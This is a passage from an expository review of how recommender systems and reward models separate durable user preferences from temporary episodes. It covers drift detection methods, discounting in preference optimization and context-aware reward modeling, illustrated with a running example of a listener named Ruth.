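We can infer little about holiday music from that result, because ratings record how much people liked something, while the season may mostly affect when they choose it. Ruth could give a Christmas film five stars in July and still not want to watch it until December. The terms were also too simple to capture her habit. An adjustment for a film changes its rating for everybody, and an adjustment for a viewer changes their ratings of everything, so neither can represent one person's liking for a certain kind of film at a certain time of year.

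Services for restaurants, travel and other local business have a stronger reason to model recurring behavior, because people eat every day and travel every few months. *FIM* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Kuaishou. It uses a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence as a sum of slow and fast waves. The system keeps the slow waves in full, which it treats as signs of lasting habits, and learns how much to reduce the faster ones, which often come from impulses and promotions.

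In a two-week online test, the researchers added a better search through each user's history in the first week and the Fourier component in the second. The component raised paid orders by 7.2 percent and the value of sales by 3.3 percent compared with the improved search alone. But two weeks is too short to show whether the system recognizes interests that return once a year, and the platform's histories went back only about two years.

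The transform also runs over the order of a user's actions rather than directly over calendar time. If Ruth books a hotel every three months and buys a drink every day, about 90 drink purchases separate two bookings. If she stops buying drinks for a month, only about 60 purchases separate them, so the interval looks shorter even though her travel habit hasn't changed. The data include a time feature, which may help the model correct for this.

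Other designs use time more directly. *Time Matters* (2025) gives a model the time of each action and the interval between actions. *Dynamic Forgetting and Spatio-Temporal Periodic Interest Modeling for Local-Life Service Recommendation* (2025) lowers the weight of an action as it ages, then raises it again at periodic "review points", though never to its original level. With a review point every twelve months, such a system could recommend Ruth's holiday music again each December, but the published version groups actions by hour.

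A system without such a mechanism may treat a pause as the end of an interest. *Interest Changes* (2025) describes a model for the content platform Lofter that uses recent activity to estimate each interest's stage in a life cycle. In an online test of more than three weeks, the model showed people fewer items from declining interests and raised the click rate by 0.38 percent. Judged by recent activity, Ruth's holiday music would also look like a declining interest by late January.

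### Two years of history

Industry systems now typically use longer user histories than the datasets used in research. *User Long-Term Multi-Interest Retrieval Model for Recommendation* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for one of Taobao's shopping services that draws on two years of each user's behavior. The system sorts this history by product category and produces a separate long-term interest for each category it expects the user to want next. A short-term encoder processes up to 100 recent actions. Halving the length of the long history lowered the share of relevant items among the system's first 500 suggestions from 6.02 to 4.75 percent. In a three-week online test, the system increased clicks by 5.5 percent and orders by 11 percent.

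The test shows that the system is useful, but it does not isolate the value of lasting interests. Meng and colleagues added their model as an extra source of suggestions, so some of the gain may have come from having more candidates. Their long-term encoder also uses recent actions to weight parts of the old history. Ruth's "long-term interest" in kitchen equipment would therefore change during an evening as she clicked on different things. That is sensible for guessing what she will buy next, but the output mixes old behavior with present context.

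### Is the long-term part a durable preference?

In these systems, "long-term" refers to the period the data covers. Zheng and colleagues' Taobao dataset runs from 25 November to 3 December 2017 and their Kuaishou dataset covers seven days, so their proxy for long-term interest is an average over about a week. Suppose a music service trained the same system on the first nine days of December. If 40 of the 50 songs Ruth played were holiday songs, the average would be close to holiday music, and the contrastive loss would train the long-term encoder to keep its output near that average. The system could then predict her next song very well on 10 December but be wrong for most of the following year.

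Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SLSREC*, treat a user's latest session as short-term and all earlier sessions as long-term. A new session begins after a gap of 90 minutes on Taobao, one day on the shopping site Tmall, and 30 minutes at a cosmetics shop. They report that these gaps gave the best predictions for Taobao and the cosmetics shop. If Ruth looks for a present for her nephew on Taobao on Monday evening and returns to the site on Tuesday morning, the model then treats Monday's search as part of her long-term interests.

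They also tested what happens without each part:

| Version | Taobao | Tmall | Cosmetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | .9076 | .8599 | .8734 |
| Without the long-term part | .8639 | .8382 | .8427 |
| Without the short-term part | .6559 | .5419 | .5249 |

These are AUC values, so without the short-term part the model was only slightly better than guessing on two of the three datasets. Removing the long-term part also lowered every score, so it does add something. But a measure that depends so heavily on the latest session is a poor test of whether the long-term part has captured lasting taste, because an encoder could improve these scores just by storing what the person was shopping for yesterday.

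Zheng and colleagues offer better evidence than the click scores. They reasoned that a purchase reflects long-term interests more than a click does, because it costs money. If their separation worked, a system trained on clicks should rely more on the long-term part when it predicts purchases. The weight on that part, α, did rise, but only slightly, from .344 to .357 on Taobao and from .253 to .276 on Kuaishou, where likes stand in for purchases. When they shuffled the order of each history, which destroys most of the short-term information, the Taobao system's score fell from .8885 to .8413 for predicting clicks and rose from .8616 to .8790 for predicting purchases.

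This shows that the whole history and the latest clicks contain different information, but the difference may not be between lasting and passing interests. Someone who compares winter coats all week and buys one on Sunday would produce the same pattern, because her purchase depends on the whole week's browsing, yet she may not want another coat for five years. The argument also assumes that expensive choices reflect lasting interests, which isn't true of a suitcase bought for one trip or a present for somebody else.

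A recommender's long-term component can appear more useful when the test covers more future items. The model in *Don't Waste It* (2025) has separate outputs for long-term and short-term interests. Compared with a model without them, it did slightly worse at predicting the next item, better over the next four, and better still over the next eight. Developers who score only the next click might therefore discard a component that improves longer-range predictions. But a person can watch eight short videos in a few minutes, so this test doesn't show how well the model predicts interests a month ahead.

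Viewing histories also depend partly on what a recommender showed. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) examined TikTok viewing histories averaging about 36,000 videos per user. On a typical day, a user spent about half their viewing time on five groups of related videos, out of more than 50 groups that the app recommended. Those five groups changed from day to day. That could mean that people's interests are short-lived, but the videos on offer also changed, and the viewing record alone can't separate the two effects. Offline tests have the same problem because they check whether a model predicts choices among videos that an earlier system selected.

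Meta has asked users directly. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on Instagram and Facebook that lists a person's inferred interests in ordinary words and lets her delete or add some. When 393 users reviewed 7,261 listed interests, they rated about 88.5 percent as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41 percent reflected things they had watched without interest, and 29 percent reflected passing interests. If those shares apply to the same review, only about 3 percent of the listed interests were rejected because they were temporary.

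That figure is encouraging, but an interest can be accurate without being lasting. In the week before a camping trip, Ruth would probably accept "camping stoves" as accurate. The system lists an inferred interest only after at least three supporting actions, but watching three videos in one evening could be enough. Her own edits override anything the system infers later and stay in force until she changes them. This protects a real preference from being overwritten, but if she adds "camping" for the trip, it will still be on the list afterward.

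One test of durability would be to stop updating the long-term part and measure how well it predicts choices one week, one month and six months later. The short-term part should soon become useless, but a durable preference should keep predicting choices. The service could show a small random selection of items during the test, so that the results don't just reflect what the recommender chose to show. Testing Ruth's taste for holiday music would mean waiting until another December.

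## How can a learner tell a real change of preference from a passing episode?

When Ruth's recent choices differ from her earlier ones, a music service has to choose her next song without waiting until next December. It must decide now whether to keep its old estimate of her preferences, replace it, or keep both for a while. *Drift detection*, which uses statistical tests to signal when a stream of data no longer follows its earlier pattern, addresses part of this problem. The whole problem is still unsolved, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes among its open questions how to tell a new hobby from an expert's settled way of working.

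Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, describes four patterns of change, using a news reader named Kate:

- In *sudden* drift, Kate gets an assignment about meat prices in New Zealand and starts reading about them at once.
- In *gradual* drift, she thinks about buying a flat, and property news slowly takes over from her usual stories.
- In *incremental* drift, her interests move in steps so small that only a comparison over a long period reveals them.
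- In *recurring* drift, she goes back to the biographies of racing drivers after some races, but not on a fixed schedule.

Kate's interest in meat prices will probably end when she hands in the article. It comes from her job that week, not from a change in her durable preferences, but it still counts as drift because the source of the data has changed. A detector can establish that Kate is reading different things, but that doesn't show whether she will still read them next month.

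### Adding up the evidence

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, weighs the evidence for a change one observation at a time. Suppose 30 percent of the songs Ruth plays are jazz, and the service wants to know whether the share has risen to 70 percent. A jazz song is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as likely after such a rise as before it. The test adds the natural logarithm of this ratio, 0.847, to a running total for each jazz song and subtracts 0.847 for each other song:

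new total = max(0, old total ± 0.847)

The total cannot fall below zero, so years of other music don't build up a deficit that new evidence would have to offset. The test signals a change when the total passes a threshold, say 4. Four jazz songs in a row raise the total from 0 to 3.39, and a fifth raises it to 4.24.

On average, the alarm sounds about 11 songs after a real rise to 70 percent. If the share stays at 30 percent, a false alarm occurs about once every 286 songs. Raising the threshold from 4 to 8 increases the average delay to about 23 songs but reduces false alarms to about one every 20,900 songs.

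These figures assume that each song is an independent choice, and people don't listen that way. Take the extreme case in which Ruth plays ten songs an evening, all of one kind, and has a jazz evening three times in ten. The first jazz evening then sets off the alarm, even with the threshold at 8, because ten jazz songs add up to 8.47. Counting each evening as a single observation gives very different results:

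| What the test counts | Average wait for a false alarm | Average delay after a real rise |
|---|---|---|
| Songs, threshold 4 | 3.3 evenings | 1.4 evenings |
| Songs, threshold 8 | 3.3 evenings | 1.4 evenings |
| Evenings, threshold 4 | 286 evenings | 11 evenings |

Counting by session nearly eliminates the false alarms, but the service takes more than a week longer to detect a real change. Most listeners fall between the two extremes, since their songs within an evening are similar but not identical.

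Counting evenings doesn't prevent false alarms from seasonal habits, though. If Ruth plays holiday music every evening from the first of December, a test for holiday music with the same settings will signal a change on the fifth. To ignore an episode, the test has to count in units at least as long as the episode. A service that counted each year once to rule out seasonal effects would, with a threshold of 4, need at least five years to detect any change.

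### Detectors that need less advance knowledge

A CUSUM test works best when the designer knows roughly the rates before and after the change. *Adaptive windowing* (ADWIN), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, doesn't require knowing either rate. It keeps a window of recent observations and tries every way of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it drops the older part. The window therefore grows while Ruth's taste is stable, making the estimate more precise, and shrinks after her taste changes.

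For n₀ older and n₁ newer observations, n in total, the two averages must differ by more than

√( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. Suppose 30 percent of Ruth's last 100 orders were vegetarian, and the share then rises to 70 percent. With δ at .05, the method needs about 42 new orders before it discards the old ones, roughly four times as many as the CUSUM test. That is the cost of a guarantee that covers a change of any size at any time. If Ruth orders once a week, it will recommend lamb for most of a year after her taste has changed.

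*Bayesian online change-point detection*, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay described in the same year, produces a probability instead of an alarm. After every observation, it updates the probability of each possible date for the last change. A date becomes more probable if the data since then predict the new observation well. The designer also has to state how often changes occur.

Suppose Ruth's usual share of vegetarian orders is 30 percent, there is a 1 percent chance of a change before each order, and after a change every new share is equally likely. If she then orders only vegetarian food, the probability that her pattern has changed rises as follows:

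| Vegetarian orders in a row | Probability of a change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 8 | 96% |

An assistant can do more as these numbers rise. At 13 percent it might add one vegetarian restaurant to its suggestions, and at 52 percent it might ask Ruth a question.

But the 96 percent is the probability that something changed, and a vegetarian friend staying for eight weeks would also change Ruth's orders. When the friend leaves, the method will correctly detect a second change. To estimate how long the new pattern will last, the assistant needs information about how long such patterns usually last, for Ruth or for people like her. Knowing the cause also helps, so a recorded life event, such as a new job, can be more informative than several further orders.

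Data on how often interests change could improve the designer's starting assumption. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which draws on about a million records of real user activity, found that 8 percent of 1,554 sustained interests were emerging and 13 percent were fading. It therefore seems reasonable to start by assuming that most interests are stable, but a detector needs a rate of change per week or month, which these percentages don't provide.

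### Finding the join between two playlists

Eskandanian and Mobasher (2018), in *Detecting Changes in User Preferences using Hidden Markov Models*, looked for changes in listeners' music preferences. They used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a listener is always in one of a few unobserved states. Each state has its own probabilities of producing particular albums, and each possible move between states has a fixed probability. They estimated these probabilities from many sequences of albums at once. They then found the most likely series of states for each sequence and placed the change at the most probable switch from one state to another.

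Nobody knows when a real listener's taste changed, so they made their own changes. They took pairs of Spotify playlists, cut a stretch from each, and joined the two. The combined lists averaged about 80 items, and the error is the distance between the true join and the estimated one:

| Method | Average error, in items |
|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model, 2 states | 16.3 |
| Hidden Markov model, 10 states | 17.1 |
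| Cumulative sum | 21.9 |
| Sliding partition | 24.2 |
| Random guess | 26.1 |

An error of 16 items in a list of 80 is better than guessing but not precise. The comparison with the cumulative sum is weak evidence about Page's original test. As Eskandanian and Mobasher describe their version, it adds up the items themselves until the sum crosses a threshold. It never subtracts the amount expected without a change, so the sum grows with the length of the list whether or not the music changes.

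Every list also contained exactly one join, so the experiment measured how well each method locates a change that certainly happened. It could not measure how often a method reports a change when there is none. People also switch playlists when they change activities, such as when they finish dinner and start washing up, so a join may not reflect a change of preference. A method that finds such joins could be very useful for dividing a history into episodes. A learner could then count each episode once, like the evenings in the CUSUM example.

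The researchers then recommended music using only the part of each list after the estimated change, and this beat methods that used the whole list. But they had taken the test items from the end of the second playlist, so ignoring the first one was bound to help. It might not help when a listener returns to her old music the next morning.

### Extending a trend in one person's taste

A learner can estimate the direction in which someone's taste is moving and project it forward, instead of looking for a break as detectors do. *Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences* (Lo, Liao and Chang, 2015) proposed this approach. For each period, the method starts from the taste factors that ordinary matrix factorization found for a person and adjusts them to fit the ratings she gave in that period. If she rated nothing, she keeps her original factors, so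 missing data isn't mistaken for a change in taste.

They then looked for a rule connecting one period to the next:

tastes now = A × tastes before + b

Here A is a table of numbers that describes how each taste affects the next period's tastes, and b is a constant shift in tastes. Each person has their own A and b. The fitting procedure penalizes departures from "no change", so most people's rules should leave most of their tastes unchanged. Applying the rule once more gives a forecast for the test period. The timeSVD++ model also has a trend for each person, but a simpler one.

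| Dataset | Error without tracking | Error with tracking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciao (shopping) | 1.1099 | 1.0540 | 5.04% |
| Epinions (shopping) | 1.1287 | 1.1189 | 0.87% |
| Flixster (films) | 1.1189 | 1.1102 | 0.78% |
| MovieLens (films) | .8170 | .8150 | 0.24% |

On artificial data with built-in drift, the reductions ranged from 7 to 27 percent. The improvement was large only for Ciao, which had just 826 test ratings.

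Lo and colleagues report that the gains came mostly from users whose tastes had drifted. This is partly true by construction, because for the real datasets they identified drift from the model's own estimates. A user whose estimated tastes didn't move gets almost the same predictions with and without tracking, so she can't contribute much to the gain. The finding does show that, where the estimates moved, tracking improved predictions more often than it worsened them.

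One of their examples suggests that some of the gain may come from tracking how generously people rate products rather than which products they like. A Ciao user gave five products four or five stars in the test period, and the tracking model predicted all five ratings better than the standard model did. But each of its predictions was almost exactly 20 percent higher than the standard one, so she seems to have become a more generous rater, which would leave the order of her recommendations unchanged. Her estimated tastes had also changed in only one of the five training periods, so the model based its forecast of a trend on a single change.

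### Giving old comparisons less weight

Reward models and AI assistants usually learn from comparisons pooled across many people, often collected over months or years. The simplest way to favor recent data is a *sliding window*, which uses only the latest observations. *Discounting* reduces the weight of older observations more gradually, multiplying it by a number below one, the *discount factor*, for each step of age. With a factor of .95, an observation ten steps old counts for 60 percent of a new one, and one fifty steps old counts for 8 percent.

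Son and colleagues applied discounting to direct preference optimization. Their version of the Bradley–Terry model, as mentioned earlier, lets the scores change over time:

P(a over b at time t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a, t) − r(b, t)))

With a separate score for every date, there would be far too little data to estimate each one. Their method, *non-stationary direct preference optimization*, therefore estimates only the scores that hold now, at time T. It uses old comparisons as increasingly unreliable evidence about them, and training minimizes

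Σ γ^age × −log P(chosen response over rejected response at time T)

where γ is the discount factor and the newest training comparisons have an age of zero. As γ approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary training penalty. The score of a response is a constant times the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the response is under the model in training, divided by how probable it is under the model from which training started. Each comparison pushes the model toward the chosen response, as usual, but old comparisons push less.

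They also proved an upper limit on the method's *regret*, the reward lost by using the learned model instead of the best one for time T. With n comparisons, the limit shrinks in proportion to n^−1/4. For standard methods it shrinks faster, in proportion to n^−1/2, but that guarantee holds only if preferences never change. Halving the limit therefore takes 16 times as much data when preferences drift, compared with 4 times as much when they don't.

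The proof makes several assumptions. The model must have a simple form, every time step must supply data, and the designer must know an upper bound B on how far preferences move in total. The best discount factor then follows from B, the number of time steps T and the number of features d:

γ = 1 − √(B / dT)

The more preferences drift, the faster a learner should forget old comparisons. In the researchers' first simulation, preferences over 8 features stayed the same for 33 steps, changed steadily for 33 and then stayed at their new values until step 100. The total movement was about 3.1, so the formula gives a factor of .94, but the learner predicted more than 80 percent of the test comparisons correctly with any factor from .5 to .97. After enough training, a sliding window did about as well when it covered the last 33 steps, the period since preferences had settled. Longer windows included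 outdated comparisons and did worse.

### How the language-model tests produced drift

For tests with an actual language model, Llama 2, Son and colleagues needed comparisons whose preferences changed at a known time. They made them in three ways, each with 100 time steps:

| What changed | How it changed | Largest reported advantage over standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers from the United States gave way to answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil | Gradually | Nearly 10 points |
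| Labels from one reward model gave way to labels from another | Suddenly | About 20 points |
| Scores for helpfulness gave way to scores for safety | Suddenly | About 20 points |
| Scores for helpfulness gave way to scores for safety | Gradually | More than 10 points |

The points are percentage points of accuracy in predicting the newest preferences. The advantage was greatest when the change came late and reversed most of the comparisons. When one reward model replaced another, the two methods did about equally well if the change reversed 70 percent of the comparisons or fewer. Discounting did no harm when there was no change.

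Standard training can miss a preference change that comes late in the data. Suppose the labels switch at step 81 of 100 and every comparison reverses. Only 20 percent of the training data then reflects the new preferences, so standard training learns the old ones. With a discount factor of .95, those last 20 steps carry 65 percent of the total weight, so training learns the new preferences instead.

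For the switch from helpfulness to safety, the researchers used the date of the change to set the discount factor. With a change at step 80, their formula gives a factor of .77, so the last comparison before the change has less than 1 percent of the weight of the newest one. This is close to deleting everything before the change, which is easy for anyone who knows the date. The test with two reward models used a fixed factor of .95 and is better evidence of how well discounting works without that knowledge.

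In these experiments, preferences changed because one country's opinions replaced another's, or one piece of software replaced another as the judge, not because a person changed her mind. The new preferences also always lasted until the test, so the method was never tried on an episode that was about to end. The experiments show that discounting works when the newest data is the best guide to what comes next, but they cannot show how often that is true.

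### Where discounting goes wrong

Suppose a music service multiplies the weight of Ruth's past choices by .95 each week. On 1 December, her choices from the last week of the previous December have only about 9 percent of their original weight. The most recent ten weeks, all from the autumn, make up 40 percent of the total weight.

The result is worse than slow learning. Let Ruth choose holiday music 90 percent of the time during four weeks of December and 10 percent of the time in the rest of the year. After several years of data, the discounted estimates are:

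| Date | Estimated share of holiday music | Actual share over the next four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December | 11% | 90% |
| 1 January | 26% | 10% |

The estimate is near its lowest just before the season starts and at its highest just after it ends. Anyone who used it to choose Ruth's music would offer her more carols in January than in early December.

Slower discounting would help a little. With a discount factor of .99 per week, evidence from the final week of last December keeps 62 percent of its weight. But when Ruth's taste changes permanently, the new evidence takes 69 weeks to outweigh the old, compared with about 14 weeks at .95. A learner with a single discount factor therefore cannot both retain last year's evidence about holiday music and adjust quickly to a new diet.

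A discounted estimate, like recommenders that infer interests from recent activity, can't distinguish a habit that has ended from one that is out of season.

### Forgetting only what has gone wrong

Ruth may stop wanting long answers and still want accurate ones. Applying a discount factor to all her data weakens the evidence for both preferences. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) propose a system that forgets selectively. It chooses one of several responses, receives a rating for that response only, and tracks its certainty about each combination of features, such as length and formality. In standard systems of this type, certainty only grows, so the system may never test a well-established preference again. When a prediction is unusually wrong, PEARL lowers its certainty, but only about the features of that response. It then tries other responses with those features.

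The test used ratings of chatbot answers from PRISM. After initial training, the researchers reversed all of some users' ratings, so that their best answers became their worst. When half the users had their ratings reversed, the average rating of the chosen responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, was .641 for PEARL, .601 for a learner that never experimented and always chose the response with the highest predicted rating, .560 for the best sliding window, and .542 for random choice. Without any reversal, PEARL did about as well as the learner that never experimented (.681 and .684).

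The sliding window did so poorly because it also discarded good information about the users who had not changed. For the users who had changed, none of the old information was still valid, because the experiment reversed their preferences, so that somebody who had liked accurate answers now preferred inaccurate ones. The experiment therefore supports discarding old information about some users and not others. It doesn't test the more interesting case of Ruth, who changes one preference and keeps the rest.

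The researchers prove that their measure of a user's recent errors responds to a shift within one interaction. The measure is a running average:

new average = 0.3 × old average + 0.7 × latest error

If Ruth's average error is .1 and a vegetarian dinner produces an error of .6, the average jumps to .45, so a single vegetarian guest is enough to cause a false alarm. If the next two errors are .1 again, the average falls to .21 and then .13. A false alarm therefore does limited damage, because the system experiments for a while instead of concluding that Ruth is vegetarian. The size of that damage is unknown because the reversed users in the test never changed back.

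Experimenting also seems to help with slower changes. *PREFER* (2026), a system for summarizing product reviews, was tested on a simulated user whose interest moved steadily from one aspect of a product to another. Two versions of the system both lagged behind the change, but the one that selected some of its material at random recovered better. A system that shows only what the user liked before gets little evidence that she would now like something else.

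### Keeping old patterns for later

To handle a seasonal preference such as holiday music, a learner needs to be able to stop using a pattern without deleting it. One group of methods that Žliobaitė reviews divides the history into blocks, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions. These methods weight each model by how well it would have predicted recent choices or similar past cases. A model trained on December listening can have almost no influence in July and regain it in winter.

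Suppose the service keeps an everyday model, which gives holiday music a 10 percent chance each evening, and a December model, which gives it 90 percent. At the end of November, the December model has a weight of 1 percent. Each evening of holiday music is nine times as likely under the December model, so its weight rises to 8 percent after one evening, 45 percent after two and 88 percent after three. The service doesn't have to learn Ruth's holiday favorites again, because the December model still stores them. In January the everyday model regains its weight just as quickly. If the service also uses the calendar, it can raise the December model's weight before Ruth plays any holiday music.

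Continuing to train one model on the newest data is a poor substitute for telling a real change of preference from a passing episode. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) describes training a language model first on one goal and then on another, using comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Afterward, accuracy on the first goal was 61.4 percent in one case and 55.4 percent in the other, where 50 percent is neutral. The earlier preference had weakened but not disappeared, and the model had no way to restore it when the old circumstances returned.

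For assistants that keep written memories, *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes the decision as a choice between revising the stored picture of the user, preserving it, and keeping the new observation separate. The system in *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) can do all three. It stores stable, contextual and temporary preferences in separate layers. Without new support, confidence in a preference halves in about 69 days in the stable layer, 7 days in the contextual layer and 33 hours in the temporary one. The system quarantines doubtful claims so that they cannot affect any answer, and deletes them if no further evidence arrives within 14 days. It can also limit a preference to one situation, or ask the user when it is too unsure to decide.

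The researchers tested it on simulated conversations. On sudden changes, it did no better than a baseline that favors recent information. It did better when a user alternated between two preferences or held different ones in different settings. Across all kinds of change, the two systems followed genuine changes about equally often, but they differed greatly in how often they mistook sarcasm, typing errors or weak evidence for a change:

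| System | Genuine changes followed | False changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Recent information first | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Same training labels, no layers | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% |

Most of the improvement came from training on examples labeled as genuine changes of preference or not, since a simpler model trained on the same labels performed almost as well. A company could collect such labels by asking users some weeks later whether a change had lasted.

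The layers made a smaller difference, and Hossain and colleagues had to set each layer's rate by hand. When training chose the three rates, the rates drifted toward a single value and the system followed fewer genuine changes. No simulated conversation lasted as long as a year, so nothing in the data favored a slow rate. By the following 1 December, even the stable layer, at its hand-set rate, would retain at most 3.5 percent of its original confidence that Ruth likes holiday music.

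## Does giving the reward model the context solve the problem?

An obvious remedy for hidden context is to record it and add it to the reward model's input, so the score depends on the prompt, the response and a stated context.

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) divide the task into two steps, in which the system first chooses a context and then scores the responses within it. They note that two people comparing the same pair of answers may agree only about 65 percent of the time, partly because each imagines a different person asking. For example, one explanation of why the sky is blue may suit a scientist, while another may suit a five-year-old.

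### Two sources of error

Let D(c) be how much better response A is than response B in the true context c. The model's estimate is D̂, and ĉ is the context it assumes. The error in the predicted difference then has an upper limit:

error ≤ |D(c) − D̂(c)| + |D̂(c) − D̂(ĉ)|

The first term is the error the model would make even if it knew the context. The second is how far its estimate moves because it assumed the wrong context.

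Suppose a short answer is better for Ruth by 3 points in a deadline week and worse by 2 in a quiet one. The reward model estimates these differences as 2.5 and −2. If it mistakes a deadline week for a quiet one, it predicts −2 instead of 3, an error of 5. Of that, 0.5 comes from its inaccurate estimate for deadline weeks and 4.5 from using the wrong context. Confusing Tuesday with Wednesday would add no error if Ruth wants the same answers on both days.

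Often the model can't settle on one context and has to weigh several. If p(z) is the chance of context z given the prompt, and p̂(z) is the model's estimate of that chance, the limit becomes

error ≤ Σ p(z) · |D(z) − D̂(z)| + Σ |D̂(z)| · |p(z) − p̂(z)|

This version measures the error in the average over contexts, and a model can get the average right but still give Ruth the wrong kind of answer on a particular day. If 30 percent of her questions come in deadline weeks, the average advantage of a short answer is 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.5. A model with exact values for all these numbers has zero error, but it gives her long answers in every deadline week.

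A more detailed context makes scoring easier but is harder to infer. At the extreme, the context "Ruth prefers answer A" makes scoring trivial, but inferring it is the original problem.

### Preferences that reverse with the context

To test the scoring step alone, Pitis and colleagues needed comparisons that nobody could judge without the context. They had GPT-4 Turbo write prompts with two responses and two contexts, so that each response was better in one of the contexts. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An opening about vitamins suits a student in a nutrition class, while one about restaurant profits suits a student in a business competition. The dataset has 10,167 such pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. Each context appears both as a short criterion and as a longer scenario that only implies what matters.

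Without the context, every model scored about 50 percent, as intended. With it, accuracy rose:

| Judge | Given a criterion | Given a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on paired contexts | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| People (100 samples) | 97% | 95% |

The trained model did as well as people, but the test contexts came from the same generator as its training data, and the researchers had designed them to be clear. On a dataset from another group, training raised its accuracy from 67.9 to 78.7 percent. These models are long superseded, so the exact scores are mainly of historical interest. The experiment showed that a small model can learn to score within a stated context if its training data force it to use that context.

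Inferring the context proved harder. The researchers used 1,000 real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbot answers. Nobody had recorded the context, so they asked GPT-4 to guess it. Guesses based on the prompt and the two answers raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2 to 78.1 percent. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the person had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9 percent, but that figure is hard to interpret because a context written with knowledge of the choice can reveal the choice.

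A person's past choices are a fairer source. The researchers wrote five user profiles, had GPT-4 choose as each user would, and then asked it to reconstruct each profile from some of those choices. Average accuracy was 52.8 percent without a profile, 63.7 percent with a profile inferred from two choices, 76.2 percent with one inferred from 32, and 80.3 percent with the true profile. But each simulated user had one fixed profile. If Ruth made her 32 choices during a deadline week, the profile inferred from them would describe someone who is always in a hurry.

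### Picking out the relevant fact

Real user histories contain many facts, few of which matter to any one question. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave models a profile with about 200 statements about a user's values and four about her style preferences, then asked which of two responses she would prefer. The best models were right less than 75 percent of the time with the full profile, but more than 99 percent of the time when given only the relevant statements.

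The 99 percent figure is partly due to the design, because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly from the relevant statements. The drop of about 25 points is still informative, because the full profile contained the same statements among many others. When a user's values and style preferences favored different responses, the models tended to choose the one that matched the style preferences.

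Examples of past choices can also mislead a model. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models whose prompts include a user's earlier comparisons. The researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some of these comparisons, which should suggest a user with opposite tastes, but 86 percent of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. The models did use the examples, since adding them raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48 to 97 percent. The researchers suspect that this model relied on clues such as which questions a user had asked before. Such a model might recognize Ruth from her questions about mortgages without learning which answers she liked.

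Their remedy uses each past comparison to slightly adjust some of the model's weights, in a direction that depends on which response the user chose, so reversing the label reverses the adjustment. The method improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over earlier methods. With it, the model reflects Ruth's choices more accurately, but the method adds no information about whether those choices still apply.

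### A cold stove

A reward model that is given the context still has to learn what the context changes. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) builds in the assumption that context usually changes how much a feature of the situation matters, while the person's underlying preference stays the same. For example, a robot carrying things around a kitchen should keep away from a hot stove, but its distance from the stove is irrelevant when the stove is cold, even though the owner values safety as much as before.

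Their system first learns a *calibrated feature*, which adjusts a measurement such as distance to reflect the context. It then learns fixed weights for the calibrated features. Suppose the owner gives safety a weight of 2 and speed a weight of 1:

| Route | Safety, hot stove | Safety, cold stove | Speed | Total, hot | Total, cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the stove | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
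| Around it | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The robot goes around the stove when it is hot and over it when it is cold, using the same weights both times. Similarly, Ruth may always value both her time and a full explanation, and a deadline may change only how much time she loses to a long answer.

Her choices alone could not confirm this account, because a temporary increase in the weight on time would produce the same behavior. The researchers therefore also show a person two situations and ask in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove, or whether there is no difference. If the stove is off in both, the right answer is "no difference", wherever the robot is.

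In simulations with a robot arm, the method needed a tenth as many preference comparisons as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. With only 5 to 10 comparisons, it was up to 15 percent more accurate. These counts exclude an earlier stage in which every method received 100 answers, or 300 when all three features depended on context. If one method then needs 5 comparisons per task and another needs 50, the totals are 105 and 150 for a single task, and 150 and 600 for ten tasks that share the same features. The method is therefore mainly useful when a system can reuse what it has learned.

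The 100-answer test also gave the new method an advantage, because the researchers told it which feature depended on context. Its lead shrank when all three features depended on context. In some simulations, the method failed to learn the motivating example, that distance from a cold stove is irrelevant, because the randomly chosen questions covered too few of the important situations.

Twelve people then taught the system how a robot should handle sharp utensils near a person and how it should move near a stove. Their ratings of the result improved with more answers but leveled off between 50 and 100 answers per feature. Six of the twelve wanted some variation on the most common rule for keeping a distance from people, and five wanted some variation on the one for stoves. These are personal patterns of the kind Mischel and Shoda described, so a rule learned from the average user would not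 suit everyone. But Ruth would not give a music app anywhere near 50 answers about a single feature.

### Do people want their context used?

An assistant may know a relevant fact about Ruth and still annoy her by mentioning it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how people react to answers based on their own histories. Participants assembled profiles from their ChatGPT use and recent events, then compared pairs of answers to their own past questions. In each pair, one answer drew on nine retrieved memories and the other on none. After quality checks, 821 judgments from 87 people remained, including 148 ties.

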